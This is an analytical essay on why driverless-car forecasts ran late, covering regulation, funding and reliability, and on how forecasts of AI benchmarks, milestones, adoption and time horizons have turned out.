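Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but companies couldn't apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver until 15 May 2026. The national government issues the permits, and in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Transport for London hadn't said when it would publish its guidance on consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee doubted that safety results from American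 cities would hold on London's more complex roads.

On 3 September Uber and the British company Wayve opened a paid service in London, but each car still has a licensed driver at the wheel. The companies had used the older private hire licence, which requires one. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) calls the reason "legal rather than technical", but it is less clear than in New York that the law was the obstacle. The driverless route had been open for more than three months, and no company had completed even its first stage in London. That could mean the process is slow, or that the companies weren't ready to take the driver out.

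In China, companies need a series of permits. Shanghai allowed the first road tests in March 2018, on a 5.6-kilometre stretch, according to the Shanghai government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025). The city licensed its first automated taxis in 2023 and let passengers book driverless ones in July 2024. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes the last big test before full commercial approval, a "demonstration" licence that lets a company carry paying passengers. Because regulators grant each permit as the cars become ready for it, the dates of permission and readiness always fall close together. Comparing them can't show whether companies were waiting for permits or regulators were waiting for the technology.

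China's permit freezes are easier to interpret. In late 2024, regulators stopped approving permits for several months after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that regulators stopped approvals again in April 2026, after more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March. During the second freeze, companies couldn't add cars, start tests or enter new cities. Some cities began issuing permits again after a safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

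The first freeze was political and the second followed a technical failure. Together they probably lasted less than a year. Local rules are also loosening. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports that a revised law in Shenzhen opened the way to city-wide driverless taxis from 1 July 2026.

### Whether the companies ran out of money

Rinehart cites a late-2022 estimate that companies had together invested at least $160 billion in automated vehicles, ten times the $16 billion Waymo raised in February 2026. But many companies spent the money on separate attempts at the same problem, and most of them stopped. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, and Lyft closed its own in 2021. In 2022 Ford and then Volkswagen abandoned Argo AI, the start-up they had both backed.

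The pandemic came too late to explain why promises due by 2019 were missed, and Waymo opened its Phoenix service during it. Rinehart still calls it a turning point, because it pushed ride-hailing companies to cut costs. But most of the companies that quit had expected to have a product by about 2021. When none was in sight, further spending was hard to justify, so the closures were at least as much a result of the delay as a cause of it.

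The cost of the cars is not a very convincing explanation for the delay. If a robotaxi costs $150,000 with its sensors and computers, the 20,000 Jaguars that Waymo forecast in 2018 would have cost $3 billion, about a tenth of the profit that its parent company Alphabet made that year. At that price, growing from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, as Waymo now plans, would cost $2.4 billion, or 15% of its latest funding round. Alphabet could have paid for a large fleet much earlier if the cars had been ready to earn money.

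The cars also have to earn enough, and they drive many of their miles without a passenger. In California, according to Hubbard's figures, the share of miles Waymo's cars drove without a passenger rose from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third. The distance driven per ride rose from about 6.7 miles to about 8.2, and the average passenger was on board for 4.25 of those 8.2 miles. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, been preparing to enter new areas, or still been recovering from its freeway pause. The share should fall again if either of the last two is the main reason.

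Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make a profit. The remote assistants look fairly cheap. If 70 of them are on duty around the clock at $30 an hour each, they cost about $350,000 a week, or about 70 cents for each of the 500,000 weekly rides Waymo was giving by June 2026. The people who charge, clean, repair and rescue the cars probably cost much more. The Chinese companies Pony AI and WeRide aren't profitable yet, so money could still slow the rollout even though it didn't hold up the first service.

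### How much delay each cause explains

Google forecast in 2012 that commercial driverless cars would arrive before 2017, which was nearly four years too early. Nearly all of the delay was the time it took to make the cars reliable enough. Regulation caused almost none of it, because Google and then Waymo could lawfully run cars without drivers in at least one state for most or all of the delay. Lack of money also caused little of it, because Alphabet kept funding the work.

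Rules explain somewhat more of the delay in reaching ten cities, which Waymo did 31 months after the July 2023 deadline in Paul Christiano's bets. Only two of the first ten metropolitan areas, San Francisco and Los Angeles, are in California. Waymo served six areas before it added four on 24 February 2026. If San Diego, Sacramento and New York had all opened before then, it would have had nine and still reached ten that day. Washington, D.C., where the law also required a driver when Waymo announced plans to launch there, could have brought the total to ten sooner. But Waymo added only two areas in 2025, its fourth and fifth, so better laws would probably have brought the date forward by months, not years.

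The loss of Cruise probably mattered more. People were already discussing eight possible cities in July 2023, and if Cruise had kept expanding, the tenth city might have come in 2024, one to two years sooner than it did. Cruise stopped expanding because of a safety failure and because GM was unwilling to keep funding it. But this doesn't explain the missed bet, because Cruise lost its permits three months after the deadline.

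Waymo forecast that by 2022 it would have enough cars for a million rides a day, and it fell short by far more than any law can explain. In June 2026 it gave about 71,000 paid rides a day. Even if opening in New York had doubled that, Waymo would have reached a seventh of its target. A closed city also limits a company less while the company has few cars, because it can use them elsewhere. Waymo did this when it opened in Texas the month Hochul withdrew her plan.

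Regulation has therefore mattered more in the rollout than in the early stage, and its share of the delay is likely to grow. While the cars were unreliable, a permit would have made little difference. Now permission may be the main thing missing in some places. In February 2026 Waymo aimed to start service that year in more than 20 cities, including London and Tokyo. By mid-November it was operating in 15 American cities, and London had yet to let anyone carry passengers without a driver.

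## How forecasts about AI itself have turned out

Most forecasters of driverless cars and molecular manufacturing gave dates that were too early. Since about 2021, forecasters of AI capabilities have more often given dates that were too late, in some cases by decades. Several of the best-known forecasts of how people would use AI, however, gave dates that were far too early.

Forecasts of how AI will do on tests and forecasts of when people will use it at work need separate scores, because a model can pass a test years before anyone relies on it at work. Google's cars similarly did well in demonstrations years before they carried customers.

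### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prize money to professional forecasters for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a collection of competition math problems that his group had released. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high.

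*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022. Forecasters had expected that score about three years later, which gives a slippage ratio of roughly 0.2. The result came out on the last day that counted for the 2022 forecast, so a day's delay would have made that forecast look much better, though it would have made almost no difference to their forecast for 2025.

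Progress also beat the forecasts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams (68% against a forecast of 57%), and by a smaller margin on a test of understanding video. It was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which measured how well models classify pictures deliberately altered to cause errors. Of the four, this benchmark most resembles the problem that delayed driverless cars, because it tests whether a system still works in adverse conditions.

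Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. Google's model had already reached around the 75th percentile of that forecast in 2022, so lack of effort may not explain why the other forecasters were wrong.

Some people learned from the surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but the professional forecasters he had first hired were again much too low on MMLU. By the start of 2025 the best MATH score was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

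A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting on all kinds of questions. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this by 2025 and the AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

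Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are little more evidence than one wrong forecast.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and experts did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individually,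 they did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, would become feasible (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to.

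At first these forecasts looked very good. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) counted six milestones for which the researchers' dates had been too early and six for which they had been too late. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached ten milestones, when the researchers had expected about nine. He gave them a Brier score of 0.19, later corrected to 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. In his original calculation, shortening or lengthening all the forecast times by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse.

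The balance depends partly on which answers the scorer uses. Grace's team asked half the researchers for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The second question usually produced later dates. Alexander and Levermore used only the answers to the first. In those answers, the researchers expected AI to write a good school history essay in 2023, which Alexander calls exactly right. The published estimate, which combines the answers to both questions, was 2026.

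The same team asked researchers about the same milestones again in summer 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast, and eight of them before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. The researchers did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although a program had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, met five of the nine milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

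Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a problem that seems hard but not impossible, whatever year they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the median date for a milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had only repeated the same number of years. Musk also kept forecasting that driverless cars were about a year or two away, which was always too early. The researchers' forecasts were too late because progress had sped up.

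Their dates for human-level AI changed in a similar way. The surveys defined it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that when some of the 2016 respondents answered again in 2019, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. They became more cautious shortly before the largest advances. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date in the main surveys was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

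The 2047 estimate is rough, because researchers' answers depended on how the question was asked. Those asked for the year with a 50% chance gave 2040, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 2057. When Grace's team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents gave 2116. Those two events should be nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

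### Mathematics in 2026

The 2023 respondents expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Their median estimate was 27 years, or 2050. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof came about 24 years ahead of the forecast.

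A strict judge could object that Claude had human input, because Alpöge guided the approach. But AI has also solved problems with very little guidance. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model worked mostly from single prompts. It is debatable whether any of those problems is famous enough to count. Even if the strict version takes until 2030, the forecast will have been 20 years too late.

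The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. AI may not have reached this milestone yet, because it requires AI to come up with the theorems as well, and OpenAI had given its model the problems.

New benchmarks now become obsolete quickly. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score on MATH took more than three years to rise by a similar amount.

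ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, stayed difficult for an even shorter time. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, though humans could solve every environment. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). None of the surveys asked about these two tests, so there is no forecast to score, but the tests show how quickly a forecast based on last year's results can go out of date.

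The table compares forecasts of individual abilities. The dates for 2016 are the published ones that combine both ways of asking.

| Ability | Forecasters | Median date | Outcome | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | Researchers, 2016 | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 2.2 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Researchers, 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1.2 |
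| Write a good school history essay | Researchers, 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | About 0.7 |
| Solve half the problems in MATH | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 2025 | 2022 | About 0.2 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | Researchers, 2022 | 2032 | 2022 | Below 0.1 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Researchers, 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | About 0.1 |

Alexander's even count of early and late forecasts was therefore a misleading summary of the 2016 survey. In 2023 some milestones were a few years late, but the mathematical ones weren't due until the 2050s, so they could not yet be late. For example, the researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in about 2050. Given the results since 2025, it has almost certainly done so already.

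### Truck driving

Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated when machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave years put a 10% chance on 2021, 50% on 2026 and 90% on 2036, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The combined estimate in the published paper was 2027.

The median date has just arrived, so it is too early to say the forecast was wrong. In 2025 Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. But that is a small part of what truck drivers do, and the question required machines to do the whole job more cheaply than human drivers. If machines first meet that standard in 2030, the slippage ratio will be about 1.4, the same as for Christiano's bet on robotaxis in ten cities.

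The AI researchers were clearly a better guide than car makers, who in the same year were promising driverless cars within about four years. The researchers predicted that driverless trucks would take ten years, and they were asked only about feasibility, not about whether anyone would adopt the trucks.

### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

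Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. A hospital that followed the advice would have been short of radiologists in 2021, when Hinton's five years were up, and still short in 2025.

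The claim about ability is harder to score. Within a few years of Hinton's remark, AI programs could match radiologists at spotting particular conditions on test images, so on a narrow reading he was about right. But radiologists also choose which scans to take, talk to other doctors and patients, and deal with unusual cases. Programs that do well on one hospital's images often do worse on another's. Driverless cars had a similar gap between a good test drive and a working taxi service.

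Hinton's error seems to have been treating image reading as a radiologist's whole job. Money is a poor explanation, since he had no radiology product to promote.

### Programmers, agents and call centres

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people. Only two of the predictions were too pessimistic. The list includes only failures, so it can't show how often such predictions fail and is useful mainly as a source of examples.

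In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable cites later estimates of 25 to 30% at major companies, so the forecast failed if it was about programming in general. It looks better if it applied only to Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). In that case the slippage ratio is 3, or lower if Anthropic first passed 90% before September.

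Amodei's forecast came true first in a company that makes the model, employs people who know how to use it, and has a strong incentive to do so. Other firms may need years to catch up. A forecaster who looks only at AI companies will probably expect everyone else to adopt the technology sooner than they do.

Predictions about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, are often too vague to score. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Programmers did begin using agents widely in 2025, but because Altman wrote "might", no outcome could have proved him wrong. Keenable counts the forecast as a miss but concedes that its wording can't be tested cleanly.

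Forecasts of job losses are mostly still open. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so his forecast runs until 2030. Call centres are a good place to look for early signs, because the 2016 researchers expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as people by 2024. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Anyone who expected the work to disappear soon after AI learned to do it was wrong. But the fall ended a decade of growth, so it may be the start of a larger decline.

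### Forecasts for 2025

The best direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast comes from a survey in which the same people made both. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress for the website AI Digest. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

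| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
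| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of ability were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents had an advantage on FrontierMath and SWE-bench because OpenAI announced a much better model while the survey was still open. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

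The most striking error was that the revenue forecast was too low, even though the respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone. The forecast was low partly because it started from a figure that was several months out of date. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

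They also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. High sales of a product evidently don't mean that people see it as the country's main problem.

The AI Futures Project, which helped with that review, has also graded its own scenario. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on the measures it could check had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. This forecast of AI's abilities was too early, and it came from people who had closely followed the surprises of 2022 and 2023. The scenario's most important predictions aren't due yet.

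### Forecasts that are still open

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which is next year. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will be weak evidence about their judgement, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions, including several on the economy, are due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Both figures look low given how the same people's forecasts about the mathematics olympiad turned out, though the outcome depends on Bostrom's opinion as well as on the technology. Other questions cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and software's share of the American economy. Those answers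 will test economic forecasts much better than anything available now.

### Whether abilities come early and use comes late

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon AI would master tasks in mathematics and language, and to overestimate how soon it would replace whole occupations. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters expected AI to reach certain test scores years later than it did, and in 2023 researchers expected a famous proof decades later than it came. Hinton, in his advice on radiologists, and Amodei, in his forecast about code, both assumed that use would follow ability much sooner than it did.

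But many forecasts about particular abilities were too optimistic. Researchers in 2016 overestimated how soon AI would master Angry Birds and laundry, and forecasters in 2021 overestimated how well it would handle altered pictures. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by 2025. Forecasts made before the recent advances were also less one-sided. Open Philanthropy cites a review of 64 AI questions from July 2021 that found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

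Revenue is the main exception among forecasts of use, and a large one. It also suggests that the split between forecasts of ability and forecasts of use could partly reflect who made them. Most scored forecasts of ability come from surveys and tournaments, whose participants had little to gain from predicting an early date, while most of the famous forecasts of use come from executives and well-known scientists, and people remember them because they failed. In the one survey where the same people forecast both, they were roughly right about abilities and too pessimistic about sales.

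AI companies' revenue doesn't show that the forecasts about jobs were right, because revenue can grow without employment falling. A hospital that buys an AI program for every radiologist adds to an AI company's revenue without dismissing anyone, and it may even hire more radiologists if cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans.

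## Which of these errors to expect in forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters of driverless cars erred mostly in judging how long it would take to turn a good demonstration into a dependable service. AI forecasters may be making the same mistake now. Whether they are depends largely on how closely an expert's work resembles driving, and people who have thought hard about both kinds of work disagree.

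### What driving is supposed to prove

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks used driverless cars to set an earliest date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He reasoned that an AGI should be able to drive, and that driving takes much less than general intelligence, so AGI can't come before driverless cars. Chris Urmson had recently said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away. Eighteen experts interviewed for a book had given an average date of 2099 for AGI, which Brooks thought wildly optimistic. His own answer in the book was 2200.

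The logic is sound if AGI has to be able to drive anywhere, but the number is doubtful. One of Brooks's readers quoted Urmson's remark more fully, and in that version Urmson expected small services within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Brooks replied that Urmson had meant 30 to 50 years until level 5. The quotation fits the reader's interpretation better, so Brooks probably mistook a forecast of how fast the cars would spread for a forecast of when they would reach level 5.

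AI has also been able to do some expert work before mastering driving. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, when no car could yet drive itself everywhere a person can drive. Transformative AI has to match the economic effect of cheap experts, and it could do that without driving.

Karpathy is more careful, telling Patel that the gap between demonstration and product is very large where failure does too much harm, and that many jobs may not carry that risk. But he thinks serious programming does, because one mistake in a working system can leak the personal data of millions of people. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes online about AI forecasts, cites Karpathy to argue that driverless cars are nowhere near solved and that people who expect AGI soon should take this into account.

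*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that people and organisations adopt AI slowly where errors could do serious harm, however well it does on tests. Hospitals' continued demand for radiologists fits this argument well.

Christiano lost his bets on driverless cars, but he thinks they are a limited guide to transformative AI. In July 2023 he wrote that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the hard part is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Programmers, by contrast, can test their work and think it over before anyone uses it. He accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expects to see it throughout machine learning. Still, he considered this only a small update towards scepticism,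 and gave transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033. The people he knew who worked on driverless cars had thought his forecast for cars was far too high, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low.

All of them accept that there is a gap. They disagree about how much paid work is like driving.

### How wide the reliability gap is

The best measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to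 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

Employers wouldn't usually leave someone alone with work they got wrong half the time, so the 80% horizon matters more for practical use than the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for three earlier models show how much the two horizons can differ. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
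|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | About 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The 80% horizon grew about a hundredfold in three years, so models are quickly becoming more reliable at tasks of any given length. But the ratio between the two horizons hasn't shrunk, and it's unclear whether it has grown, because the 14.5-hour estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) puts it nearer 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. The range is wide because METR had few tasks that long. At 5.3 hours the ratio would be 5, about the same as GPT-5's.

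The figures also allow a crude estimate of how fast reliability improves. In March 2025, the best model succeeded at tasks of about an hour 50% of the time. Eleven months later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at such tasks 80% of the time, so the odds of success had risen from 1:1 to 4:1. If the odds keep quadrupling every 11 months, models will reach 99% reliability on these tasks in spring 2028 and 99.9% in late 2029, or about 18 months for each extra nine. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla took 20 to 30 months each, so this would be only a little faster.

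Two data points can't support much confidence, and METR's own curves imply a worse result. On these logistic (S-shaped) curves, the 99% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by the 3.3rd power of the ratio in the table's last column. That gives about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 9 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean the newer model is worse at the easiest tasks. More likely, the curves are wrong that far from the data.

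The curve has other problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend seems firmer than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

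Cotra's forecast shows how easily a noisy estimate can mislead. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. In November METR estimated 27 hours, close to her January forecast, although it used a new set of tasks.

### Success on tests and success at work

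METR's long tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike a lot of real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models on 1 September 2026, his extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios are 33 and 41.

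The extrapolation accounts for part of this gap. METR's 80% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, extended at METR's doubling time, gives only about four hours by September, which is still 20 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a lot when the threshold is 80% success. If one task in six can't be done as given, because a file is missing or the idea is wrong, an agent has to succeed at 96% of the others to score 80% overall.

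Even so, other evidence suggests that models do worse at work than on tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Both reports can be true, because a system that can do a task may still often fail at it. Google's engineers could likewise say in 2010 that their cars could drive themselves, but that didn't establish how reliably the cars drove.

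Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

AI models do worst at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that companies improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a way to recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns for the same reason that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

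### Errors that someone can catch

Christiano's best argument is his point about testing. A driverless car gets only one attempt at a junction, but a model can attempt a task several times and keep a result that passes a test. If the model succeeds half the time and the test catches every failure, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁵).

Retrying until an answer passes a test works only if the test is good. Suppose the model is right half the time, and the test passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Then 50% of attempts are right and pass, and 5% are wrong and pass, so about 9% of accepted answers are wrong (0.05 ÷ 0.55), however many times the model tries. Retrying also doesn't help on a task that the model always gets wrong. Mathematical proofs written in a language that a computer can check are close to the ideal case, which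 helps explain why AI advanced so fast there. Legal strategies and choices of research topic are near the other extreme, because it may take years to find out that they were wrong.

Rare errors matter more when more work is done. Patel says a human driver makes one mistake every seven years, and that an agent writing code all day would do seven years' worth of work much sooner. If a programmer makes one disastrous mistake in seven years, or about 14,000 working hours, a thousand agents with the same error rate working round the clock at human speed would make one every 14 hours. To avoid having more disasters than before, a company would need agents far more reliable than its staff, or much better testing.

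Companies can also have people back up the AI, as Waymo does with remote assistants. Karpathy expects AI in call centres to handle perhaps 80% of the work and pass the rest to people, each supervising about five AIs. One of Christiano's readers also expected AI to spread as supervised assistants well before it replaced workers. Supervision lets companies use AI long before it is fully reliable, but it limits how much labour they save. If checking an answer takes a person half as long as producing it, that person's output only doubles, even if all the AI's answers are correct.

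So the reliability gap should delay AI too, though more in some uses than in others. Where an easy test catches nearly all errors, the delay will probably be much shorter than it was for cars. In medicine or the control of power stations, where errors are harmful and hard to reverse, it could be as long as it was for cars.

### Size, copying and cost

A driverless car's computer runs on the car's battery, which limits how large a model it can use. One of Christiano's readers worked out that Tesla's driving chip, at 36 watts, uses about two-thirds of one percent of the battery over ten hours of driving. A chip that needed a hundred times the power would use about two-thirds of the battery over the same ten hours. A model in a data centre doesn't have this limit, so a company can make it larger or let it work longer on a hard problem. Patel adds that cars also need small models because they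 have to react almost instantly.

Software also spreads faster than driverless cars. Waymo has to buy, equip and maintain another car for every extra passenger it carries at once, whereas an AI company can serve another customer from the same data centre. Karpathy said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world.

These advantages are large, but they don't make AI labour free. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that is nearly $6 million, far more than most experts earn, although one researcher may be running many agents at once. Transformative AI requires cheap copies of experts, so a system could match experts years before it is cheap enough to be transformative. The price of a given AI ability has usually fallen quickly, which should keep that wait short.

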